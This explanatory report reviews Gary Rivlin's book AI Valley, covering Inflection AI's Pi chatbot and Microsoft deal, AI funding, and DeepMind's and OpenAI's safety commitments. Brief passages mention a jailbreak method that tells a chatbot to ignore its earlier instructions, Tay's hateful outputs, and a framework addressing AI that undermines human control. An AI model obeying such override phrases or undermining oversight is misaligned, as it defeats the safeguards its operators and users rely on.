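# Gary Rivlin's AI Valley and his reporting on Silicon Valley's AI boom

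## Gary Rivlin and how he reported AI Valley

Gary Rivlin is an American investigative journalist who has covered the technology industry since the mid-1990s. His book *AI Valley*, which Harper Business published on March 25, 2025, is a narrative history of the investors and companies that tried to profit from artificial intelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its main character is Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Much of the story concerns Inflection AI, a startup that Hoffman helped to found in 2022. Most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024.

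### Career and prizes

Rivlin is a former New York Times reporter who has also written for Wired, Fortune, Newsweek and GQ. Porchlight Books' *About Gary Rivlin* credits him with two Gerald Loeb Awards, which honor American business journalism. Two of his early books, like *AI Valley*, cover the technology industry. *The Plot to Get Bill Gates* came out in 1999, when the rest of the industry feared Microsoft. *The Godfather of Silicon Valley*, which Apple Books' *AI Valley* page dates to 2001, is about the dot-com collapse and Ron Conway, an investor in very young companies. Rivlin had thus told the story of an earlier technology boom through one well-connected investor. Between those books and *AI Valley*, he wrote on other subjects, including New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. According to Observatory's *Gary Rivlin*, he first saw the city under water as a Times staff reporter. Miami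 Book Fair's *Gary Rivlin* says he has written eleven books.

Publishers and broadcasters usually introduce Rivlin as a Pulitzer Prize winner. The 2017 Pulitzer for Explanatory Reporting, the prize they mean, went to three organizations: the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the newspaper group McClatchy and the Miami Herald. They won it for the Panama Papers, an investigation of offshore tax havens based on more than 11 million leaked records from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, McClatchy and Miami Herald* refers to more than 300 reporters on six continents, and Rivlin's name does not appear on the page.

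Rivlin shared in the Pulitzer for the Panama Papers as one of several hundred contributors. His part was a story about soccer, the only one under his name on ICIJ's *Gary Rivlin* page. In *Leak Ties Ethics Guru to Three Men Charged in FIFA Scandal* (2016), he reported that the law firm of Juan Pedro Damiani, a member of FIFA's ethics committee, had served seven or more offshore companies with ties to Eugenio Figueredo. American prosecutors had charged Figueredo, who was once a vice president of FIFA, with wire fraud and money laundering. The firm had also acted for a company linked to two businessmen indicted in the same scandal. Rivlin wrote that the records showed no illegal conduct by Damiani or his firm. Damiani told the committee of his dealings with Figueredo one day after the reporters sent him questions, and he resigned within days of publication, according to ICIJ's *Panama Papers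 Spark High-Level FIFA Resignation and Swiss Police Raid* (2016).

For the FIFA story, Rivlin worked from private files that their owners never meant him to see. *AI Valley* depended much more on people who had agreed to talk to him.

### The technology and the race

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of examples. ChatGPT and its rivals use one kind of generative AI, the large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained to predict text. An LLM learns from enormous quantities of books, articles and web pages, rather than from rules of grammar or lists of facts written by programmers. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, and people's ratings of its answers then help to refine it further. The computing power needed to train and run AI models, known as compute, is the main cost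 apart from staff. Every question a user asks costs money to answer, and most people use chatbots without paying.

Little of the underlying science was new in late 2022. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Rivlin told Dave Davies on NPR's *Fresh Air* (March 2025) that Google had an internal equivalent of ChatGPT around 2020 but was afraid to release it. Executives remembered Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that was producing white supremacist and Holocaust-denying messages within a day. OpenAI, as a young company, had less reputation to lose.

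With ChatGPT, the public could hold a conversation with AI. People could "feel the AI", as Rivlin put it on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533*, whereas its earlier uses, in search engines and spam filters, had stayed out of sight. The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* reports that ChatGPT had one hundred million users within two months and nine hundred million a week by February 2026. Competitors now had proof of demand and a rival already meeting it. Rivlin compares the release to a starter's pistol. According to figures Davies quoted from the book, the United States had more than 3,000 AI startups by March 2023, with about 30 new ones appearing each day.

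### How the book is built

Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) has a preface, an introduction called "Trillion-dollar ambitions", nineteen chapters, an epilogue and notes on sourcing. Rivlin spends a long time on background. The opening chapter is "The creators", and in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, his own summary of the book, he says that he tells the early history largely through two researchers. Frank Rosenblatt pioneered neural networks in the late 1950s. Marvin Minsky discredited the idea and steered the field toward hand-written rules, which Rivlin thinks set it back about half a century. The fourth chapter is about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The twelfth, "'Kevin Roose, I love you'", is named after what Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist in February 2023. Pi, Inflection's chatbot, first appears in a chapter title in the fifteenth, and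 the last chapter is "The land of the giants".

The book's final subtitle names two giants, Microsoft and Google, but Rivlin had planned to write about startups. He described that plan in an April 2025 talk at the venture capital firm NFX, according to Sandbox Labs AI's *AI Valley*, an unofficial write-up of the talk. The idea came from an email in which Hoffman announced that he was co-founding his first company since LinkedIn. Rivlin meant to follow three startups: Inflection, the video-generation company Runway, and a third that would be the underdog. He expected the next Google to be a company like these. While reporting, he came to think that the expense of building models favored companies that were already rich, and that the next Google would probably be Google.

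Rivlin changed his plan but kept a single central character. "As a journalist, I always try to tell my story through characters," he said at NFX, explaining that a person's journey is more entertaining to read. Following one investor from deal to deal also shows the reader how decisions were made before anybody knew how they would turn out, and how few people were making them. The drawback is that the reader mostly gets to know people the investor knows.

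Rivlin spent more than two years reporting *AI Valley*, according to his summary of the book. KQED's *Artificial Intelligence's Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin* says he spent more than a year of that time in the San Francisco Bay Area, shadowing founders and venture capitalists. Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the British magazine Spear's, mentions hundreds of interviews.

### Hoffman's access and Hoffman's interests

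Hoffman suited the purpose because he was involved in nearly every part of the story. He co-founded LinkedIn in 2002 and became a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock in 2009. In 2015 he was among the first funders of OpenAI. Rivlin calls him an original investor, but "funder" is more exact because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and Hoffman joined Microsoft's board the next year, when he was also investing heavily in self-driving vehicles. He later sat on OpenAI's board and left in March 2023 because his investments in other AI companies might conflict with the role. By then he had co-founded Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

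The publisher's description, reproduced in New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"*, presents these connections as a selling point: "Through Hoffman, Rivlin is granted access" to Inflection, OpenAI and other companies. But Hoffman had, at one time or another, invested in or sat on the board of most of these companies, with Google the major exception. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024 and paid to license its technology, Hoffman had an interest on both sides of the deal.

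This access let Rivlin describe scenes such as an evening in September 2022 at Bill Gates's house, where some thirty people from Microsoft and OpenAI watched an unreleased OpenAI model take the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high school students. Gates had set the challenge and expected to wait a few years for a result. He chose biology because the exam requires analysis as well as recall. OpenAI was ready within months, and the model earned the top score, five out of five. Someone then asked it what to say to a father worried about his son's health, and Gates thought the reply was better than most people in the room could have given. The episode helps explain why Microsoft's leaders were so confident about OpenAI before the public had heard of ChatGPT. By Rivlin's own description, though, the audience came from OpenAI, which was selling the technology, and Microsoft,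 which had invested in the company.

Insiders' accounts call for more caution when they concern motives or the reasons for failure. Rivlin explains that Inflection ended because competing had become too expensive, which is also what its founders concluded. Poole says more bluntly that the company failed in the market. Both may be true, but founders would obviously prefer the first explanation, and a writer who has spent many months with them will hear it more often and in more detail.

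Hoffman may also have influenced the book's vocabulary. He divides much of the AI world into "zoomers", who want to build as fast as possible, and "bloomers", who are optimists but want sensible safeguards, and he counts himself among the bloomers. Rivlin adopted the terms and, at NFX, counted himself a bloomer too. The terms are handy, but they present Hoffman's position as the reasonable middle without arguing for it.

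There is also evidence that Rivlin kept some distance from Hoffman. Asked on *Fresh Air* where he stood on Hoffman's optimism, Rivlin said that he expected incredible things from AI but that people were overstating them. For instance, he did not believe it would close the gap between rich and poor countries. He said his biggest fear was so much power in so few hands, and he named Microsoft as one of the companies holding that power. Hoffman was on Microsoft's board at the time, so Rivlin would have been unlikely to make that complaint if he were anxious to please him.

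Rivlin's treatment of Pi mixes affection and detachment. He told Davies that reporters usually try to make a new chatbot misbehave, but he talked to Pi about his son's upcoming brain surgery (which went well), as an ordinary user might. The bot struck the right tone, asked how he was looking after himself and recognized his jokes. He was impressed but said its sympathy had meant nothing to him, quoting the sociologist Sherry Turkle's remark that "the performance of empathy is not empathy". His approach was a fair way to learn what Pi was like for the people Inflection had built it for, but it was a much weaker test of safety than trying to make the bot misbehave.

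Rivlin has also said at NFX that the press did "a really lousy job" on AI, having swung from cheering technology in the 1990s and 2000s to looking for the harm in everything. He evidently regards his sympathy for his subjects as a correction. Whether it overcorrects depends on the topic. He is most reliable on what the people around Hoffman did and thought they were doing. His judgments of their rivals, and of why their ventures failed, need checking against sources who weren't indebted to Hoffman.

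### Reception

Dated, independent reviews of the book are scarce. The most useful, *Is AI a saviour or a demon?* (Poole, 2025), is mixed and identifies the access problem. Poole calls the book a "deep history" that reads like a soap opera about startups, and he expects the details of Hoffman's deals to delight readers who enjoy that sort of thing. But he says it sometimes "reads like a hagiography of Hoffman", whom Rivlin describes as Silicon Valley's "philosopher-king".

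Poole also thinks the emphasis is off. The book treats Suleyman very seriously, though he is not widely thought to have contributed much technically at DeepMind. His fellow founder Demis Hassabis, who went on to share a Nobel Prize in chemistry, is mostly absent, and Rivlin calls him "snide" for questioning Suleyman's skills. Elon Musk appears only briefly, and there is little on his AI company or on Meta's Llama models. This is roughly what one would expect of a book whose reporting started with Hoffman, though no narrative could have covered every laboratory fully. Poole also objects that the story is built around the life of Inflection, a company that did not mark a turning point in the AI business.

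Other praise for the book is harder to weigh. The *AI Valley* page on Rivlin's website quotes warm reviews from India and from the Korean newspaper Maekyung, whose writer calls the book a masterpiece, but gives no dates. An advance reader on NetGalley found it comprehensive and engaging. Publishers' listings also quote praise from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times Book Review and the Boston Globe, but that praise is for Rivlin's earlier work. Some listings already carried it in December 2024, three months before *AI Valley* was published.

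Much of the attention the book received came through interviews with Rivlin. Between March and June 2025 he appeared on *Fresh Air*, CBS Mornings, KQED's *Forum*, MSNBC and Newt Gingrich's podcast, among others. His reporting on AI is mainly in the book, and his magazine pieces on the subject from the same period are excerpts from it. Bloomberg Businessweek ran the passage on Inflection's staff leaving for Microsoft, Big Think the one on Musk's break with OpenAI, and IEEE Spectrum the story of Pi. In a May 2025 post on *AI Valley*, Bhattacharji Rose mentions another excerpt in the Indian outlet Moneycontrol.

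## Inflection AI and the cost of competing with large technology companies

Hoffman, Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Inflection in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Suleyman ran the company and Simonyan was its chief scientist. By May, they had raised $225 million with no product. In *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, Kahn (2023) cites this sum as one reason Silicon Valley watched them so closely.

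Inflection wanted to build a personal assistant, which Suleyman called a "chief of staff", that would eventually handle a user's schedule, priorities and information. The company started with conversation alone, and on May 2, 2023, it released Pi, short for "personal intelligence". Pi could remember a hundred turns of dialogue between visits, at a time when ChatGPT started every chat afresh. Pi was free, but Suleyman expected to charge for a subscription later, arguing that a company whose users pay has less reason to sell their data or their attention.

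### How Pi got its manner

A model trained only to predict text can imitate almost any voice in its training data. Inflection had a "personality team" choose one for Pi. The team consisted of several engineers, two linguists and Rachel Taylor, a former creative director of a London advertising agency. Rivlin (2025) describes their process in *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot*. The team first listed traits they wanted Pi to have, including kindness and supportiveness, and traits they wanted it to avoid, including irritability, arrogance and combativeness. People then scored the model's answers. Inflection fed the scores into an algorithm that adjusted the model's internal numbers, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The team then repeated the process.

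This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some companies used it mainly to label material a model should avoid, such as sexual or violent content. Scores convey more than such labels because they also separate very good answers from acceptable ones. But RLHF can only train a model to do what raters reward, and a rater who can judge whether a reply sounds kind can't know whether months of such replies will leave a lonely person better off.

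At launch, Suleyman presented Pi's limits as a safeguard. He told Kahn that Pi did not write code, school essays or marketing plans, and that because Inflection had not designed it for general use, it was "more constrained and hopefully a little bit more safe". He also defended Pi's limits to Konrad in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, saying that "being mundane rocks". Inflection trained Pi to keep its answers short, which left less room for it to say something creepy or inappropriate. The company also studied how people got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard, for instance by telling the bot to ignore its earlier instructions, and built defenses against these methods. If a user seemed to be in danger of self-harm, Pi would recommend professional help.

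The argument is sound for some harms, since a bot that can't write code can't write malicious code. But limiting a bot's abilities does much less to prevent emotional dependence or bad advice to someone in distress, which were more likely dangers for a bot that people confided in. Kahn saw a demonstration by Suleyman, which is much weaker evidence than a test. Pi also didn't stay narrow. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later reviewed Inflection's deal with Microsoft, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists coding and mathematics among Pi's abilities by that time.

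### The money

In June 2023 Inflection raised another $1.3 billion, at a valuation of $4 billion. According to AIwire, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led the round. With the earlier $225 million, the company had raised just over $1.5 billion. It worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, to build what it described as one of the world's largest computing clusters.

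That fall, Hoffman and Suleyman met to discuss the company's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). Pi had attracted millions of monthly users, but they weren't paying. By early 2024, in Rivlin's account, the founders had realized they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months. Nobody knew how much they would need after that, though it might be $4 billion or $6 billion.

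The $2 billion was more than Inflection had raised in total. At about $167 million a month, the entire 2023 round would have lasted less than eight months. If investors had still valued the company at $4 billion before putting in the $2 billion, they would have received a third of the company, and the founders would have been asking for a larger sum within a year. Microsoft, Google and Meta each had tens of billions of dollars in reserve and did not need outside funding.

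The technology does not seem to have been the main problem. On March 7, 2024, Inflection released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about LLMs, remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's training compute was public. Still, Microsoft told the CMA that the model was comparable to many competitors on standard tests. Twelve days after the release, Suleyman and Simonyan were leaving for Microsoft.

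### The deal with Microsoft

Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024, that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and "several members" of their team, but nearly all of Inflection's roughly seventy employees went. Microsoft made a license-and-hire deal instead of buying the company. In such a deal, a large company hires most of a startup's staff and pays to license its technology.

Microsoft paid about $650 million. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, about $620 million bought a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models, so Inflection could go on selling them to others. The remaining $30 million or so bought Inflection's promise not to sue Microsoft for hiring its staff. Microsoft, which had already been lending money to Inflection, also increased Inflection's credit line and agreed to lend back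 some of the departed engineers during the transition.

Inflection's investors received either $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, and they kept their shares. Hoffman, who was on Microsoft's board, wrote on LinkedIn that all of them would have "a good outcome". Microsoft's payment could not have covered this alone, because returning $1.10 on every dollar of the $1.5 billion would take nearly $1.7 billion, over a billion more than Microsoft paid. According to the same article, Inflection drew on its own cash as well. This calculation is rough because the CMA removed the sums from its published decision and some investors may have had different terms. If it is about right, Inflection was far from broke. Its founders stopped while they could still repay everyone, rather than spend the remaining money on about six more months of competition.

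Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, thought regulators would certainly have challenged a purchase of Inflection, as they were already looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft, however, told the CMA that it hadn't bought the company because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one or for Pi's users.

The CMA first had to decide whether it could review the deal, since its powers cover mergers between "enterprises". Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", because individual employees had resigned and taken new jobs, and the license merely let them use what they knew without being sued. The CMA disagreed. It reasoned that AI products go out of date so quickly that the people developing them are the core of the business, and that these people had continued Inflection's consumer work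 inside Microsoft with their projects and habits intact. It concluded that taking on a team and its know-how could be enough to count as a merger, even if the buyer acquired nothing else.

The CMA found that it could review the deal, then cleared it on September 4, 2024. Pi ranked tenth of fourteen chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, with at most 5 percent of the total. Its traffic barely grew between January and April, while many rivals' traffic grew substantially. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as much of a threat and could copy its features if customers came to want them. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection.

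This is the best independent evidence on why Inflection failed, although it has weaknesses. The traffic data came through Microsoft, which had a strong incentive to make Pi look unimportant, and covered only website visits. The CMA said such figures had material limitations, and it relied on other evidence too. Microsoft also told the regulator that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for developing new models. That links the founders' explanation, that competing cost too much, to Poole's, that the company failed in the market. Two billion dollars a year was too much for a chatbot in tenth place, but a product with ChatGPT's audience would have had a much better chance of raising it.

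### After the deal

Inflection survived, and so did Pi, which Robison had called "soon-to-be-extinct". Under a new chief executive, Sean White, the company turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips. By 2026 it was seeking consumers again. In July Inflection AI (2026) announced Pi Journeys, a service for people going through changes such as parenthood or a new career, and added reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools to Pi. These are modest versions of the chief of staff that Suleyman had promised in 2023. The company gave no user numbers in the announcement, but said Pi now runs on "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning a model costs far less than training a leading one from scratch.

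Suleyman's responsibilities at Microsoft have changed since he arrived as chief executive of Microsoft AI, in charge of consumer products including Copilot. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what he could do there. In November 2025, once Microsoft was freer to build its own advanced models, he launched a team to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In March 2026 he gave up Copilot to focus on that work. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (Nadella and Suleyman, 2026) presented the change as long planned, but it also removed him from a struggling product. By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026, when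 *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) covered his warning about AI that improves AI.

### Whether AI favors the giants

Rivlin concludes from Inflection's story that AI favors the giants of technology. Training and running the latest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, chips are scarce, and the best researchers command salaries in the millions. In his summary of the book, Rivlin quotes an unnamed founder who predicted that no consumer AI startup would succeed in the next five to ten years. The founder had just given up on his own startup, which may have inclined him to think that nobody else could succeed either.

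Rivlin argues that training and running AI models still takes huge sums, even though the Chinese startup DeepSeek built a competitive chatbot for a fraction of what OpenAI or Google had paid. He says DeepSeek was well funded and had most likely built on the breakthroughs of American companies. He adds that experts expected a single model to cost $100 billion to train by 2027.

His point about running costs is good, because each additional user adds to a company's costs, however cheaply it trained its model. The point about borrowed breakthroughs partly weakens his argument, because if a newcomer can catch up cheaply by learning from the leaders, the leaders' spending protects them less than he supposes.

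Anthropic is a harder case for his conclusion. Seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021, and on November 19, 2026, it became the first major AI laboratory to list on the stock market (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) put its value after the first day at $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower figure, probably because it used a different share count. On either figure, a startup has become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

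In May 2026, before it listed, Anthropic announced a private round of $65 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than forty times what Inflection had raised in all. Techzine names four investment firms as the round's leaders, none of them a technology giant. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. OpenAI is also evidence against the founder's narrower forecast about consumer startups, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, although the five to ten years he forecast have not yet passed.

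Microsoft's record shows that wealth does not guarantee success in AI. The company led early in the race and then fell behind, as Herrera (2026) reported in June in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*. Only about 20 million of the 450 million customers of Microsoft 365, its office software, paid for Copilot features, or roughly 4.5 percent. Copilot's free version trailed far behind ChatGPT.

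Rivlin was right about the scale of the spending, which has grown enormously. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four largest companies' plans for capital spending in 2026, most of it on data centers and the equipment inside them. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is about $2 billion a day, as much as Inflection needed for a year. The spending is straining even these companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the plans of five companies at up to $828 billion and describes investors' alarm as the spending reduces cash flow.

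Other startups made deals like Inflection's. In June 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which was building AI assistants for business, and licensed its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Character.AI's chatbot drew more British web visits than Inflection's Pi in the CMA's figures, so a larger audience did not guarantee that a startup would stay independent.

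The laboratories that stayed independent still depend on large technology companies for much of their computing and some of their money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft can therefore profit from Anthropic's success even when customers choose Claude over Copilot.

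## DeepMind, OpenAI and what became of their safety promises

Two of the companies in *AI Valley* began with plans to protect powerful AI from commercial pressure. DeepMind's founders set conditions when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and OpenAI's founders set up their company as a nonprofit the next year. In his summary of the book, Rivlin uses these two histories to argue that safety now "takes a distant second to making money", which he blames on the rush that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Other records support much of his account but also show that several of the promises were in trouble years earlier.

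### The terms of the DeepMind sale

Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at any intellectual task. According to Rivlin, Google paid $650 million for the company and accepted two conditions: it could never use DeepMind's AI for state surveillance or military purposes, and it would create an independent ethics board. The Guardian gave the same price at the time, but Hodson puts it at $600 million in *DeepMind and Google*.

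The military condition is well supported. TIME describes a clause in the contract that explicitly prohibited military applications. In April 2025, an interviewer for TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* raised the same promise, and Hassabis defended the later change of policy without disputing that he had once obtained the promise.

Rivlin also says that the founders refused a higher offer from Facebook because they distrusted its motto, "move fast and break things". A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis confirms the higher offer but gives other reasons for the refusal. Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Distrust of Facebook may also have played a part. But if computing power was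 the deciding factor, DeepMind gave up its independence for much the same reason that Inflection's founders gave up theirs ten years later, and the conditions were an attempt to keep some control after the sale.

The evidence about the ethics board is less clear. Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. The members' names were secret, but one source said they included all three founders. Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. If he was right, the board had more legal power than Rivlin suggests but a narrower job, since it governed only a technology that didn't yet exist. It was also hardly independent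 of DeepMind if the founders were members.

In May 2021 The Verge, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. It was unclear what had happened to the original board.

DeepMind's health division had run into similar trouble earlier. In 2016 Suleyman set up a panel of outsiders to review the division's work with British hospitals, and wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. One panel member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was largely for show, according to several of Hodson's sources. The panel's chairman disagreed and said its members could speak freely in public. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the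 hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. These events took place at least four years before ChatGPT's release, so the race that ChatGPT started can't explain them.

### What Google changed in February 2025

Rivlin says that at the start of 2025 Google dropped its ban on military and surveillance uses of AI and discontinued the promised ethics board. He treats this as the end of the 2014 bargain, but Google changed the text of a different promise.

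In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published company-wide AI principles, which included a list of applications it would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the list covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. It allowed other military work, so it was weaker than the clause DeepMind's founders had obtained.

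Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. In the new text, quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google says in *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, that it will judge each project by whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The post does not mention DeepMind's ethics board. Rivlin is right about the weapons and surveillance pledges, but he seems to have dated the end of the board several years too late.

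Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He told TIME that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, rejects this defense in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), arguing that a commitment counts as a principle only if it is fixed beforehand and still holds when breaking it looks worthwhile. Turner's argument is stronger, because a list of forbidden uses can stop a project that executives badly want, whereas weighing benefits against harms leaves the decision with the executives.

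Yet on the same day Google published a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for testing its most advanced models. It added recommendations on security against theft and addressed the risk that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control. Google was expanding its procedures for this kind of risk while relaxing its rules on the use of AI in war, and Rivlin uses the word "safety" to cover both.

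### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

The consequences of the deletion became clearer in April 2026, when Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, Gemini "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner points out that "should not" isn't binding and that the contract gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

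About 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Protest had worked in 2018, but Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leaders held firm this time. Turner had spent weeks drafting a 25-page alternative with specific limits and an internal review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says they never did. His essay is one participant's account, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

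Google was probably responding more to government pressure than to money. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Google, which has many government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about, could see what might happen if it refused too. These concerns are in a sense commercial, but they are quite different from the rush for profits that Rivlin describes.

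Google did turn down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, citing Bloomberg, says an internal ethics review came before the withdrawal. An ethics review can evidently still stop a project whose purpose is obvious, but reviewers have much less to assess when a customer may use a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose without saying which.

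### Musk's exit from OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that investors could not press them to put profit before safety. Musk, one of the founders, feared that AI would doom humanity, and had quarreled that summer with Google's Larry Page, who thought it would elevate us.

The book's account of Musk's departure from OpenAI, excerpted in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"* (Rivlin, 2025), begins with a panicky call from Sam Altman to Hoffman in 2018. Musk believed OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind Google. He wanted either to take a majority stake and run it alongside his other companies, or to fold it into Tesla. Altman refused, and Musk left and cut off his support. Hoffman then committed another $10 million. Musk publicly attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla, but privately said OpenAI had no chance of success.

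Meanwhile, OpenAI's costs were rising. It had offered the researcher Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million a year plus stock to leave Google. The 2017 Transformer paper showed how a language model could weigh the words in a passage by their importance to one another. An OpenAI scientist told Wired that he made more progress in two weeks with this design than in the previous two years. But using it well required much larger models, which took more computing power to train and run.

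Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out records that put these events in a different order. In a December 2024 timeline, OpenAI (2024) says its leaders realized in early 2017, before the Transformer paper appeared that June, that they would need billions of dollars for compute. By the summer they and Musk had agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. That fall Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and the others turned him down. So the bid for control that Rivlin places in 2018 had begun the year before. Altman was also not alone in resisting it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that emails from the case show two other co-founders objecting that Musk would hold too much power.

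OpenAI published its timeline to defend itself in court, so it was bound to choose favorable evidence. In *The truth Elon left out*, which comments on passages from Musk's own filing, OpenAI says he wanted the nonprofit to continue only "in some form" and told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk maintains that the later restructuring took him by surprise. Rivlin's version is also biased, because it follows the man who asked for the money and the man who gave it. It makes the for-profit company look like Altman's answer to a crisis that Musk caused, but the founders had accepted the idea before Musk left.

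### The cap on profits

In 2019 Altman created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors in its first commercial round could receive no more than 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Hoffman led the round, although OpenAI had no business plan or product plan. He had committed $10 million the year before, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no profits to share.

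Rivlin remarks that only a venture capitalist could consider OpenAI's limit on investors' returns a cap. He is right that it did little to restrain ordinary commercial motives. An investor whose stake had grown fiftyfold would still gain from every further dollar of profit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. It would then keep some of the wealth from AGI out of private hands, but it gave nobody a reason to build more slowly or test more carefully.

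OpenAI warned investors in its funding agreement that the principles in its charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's board was responsible for enforcing those principles. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The episode showed how little power the board's legal authority gave it when the employees and the main investor were on the other side, though the dispute was not a clear choice between safety and profit.

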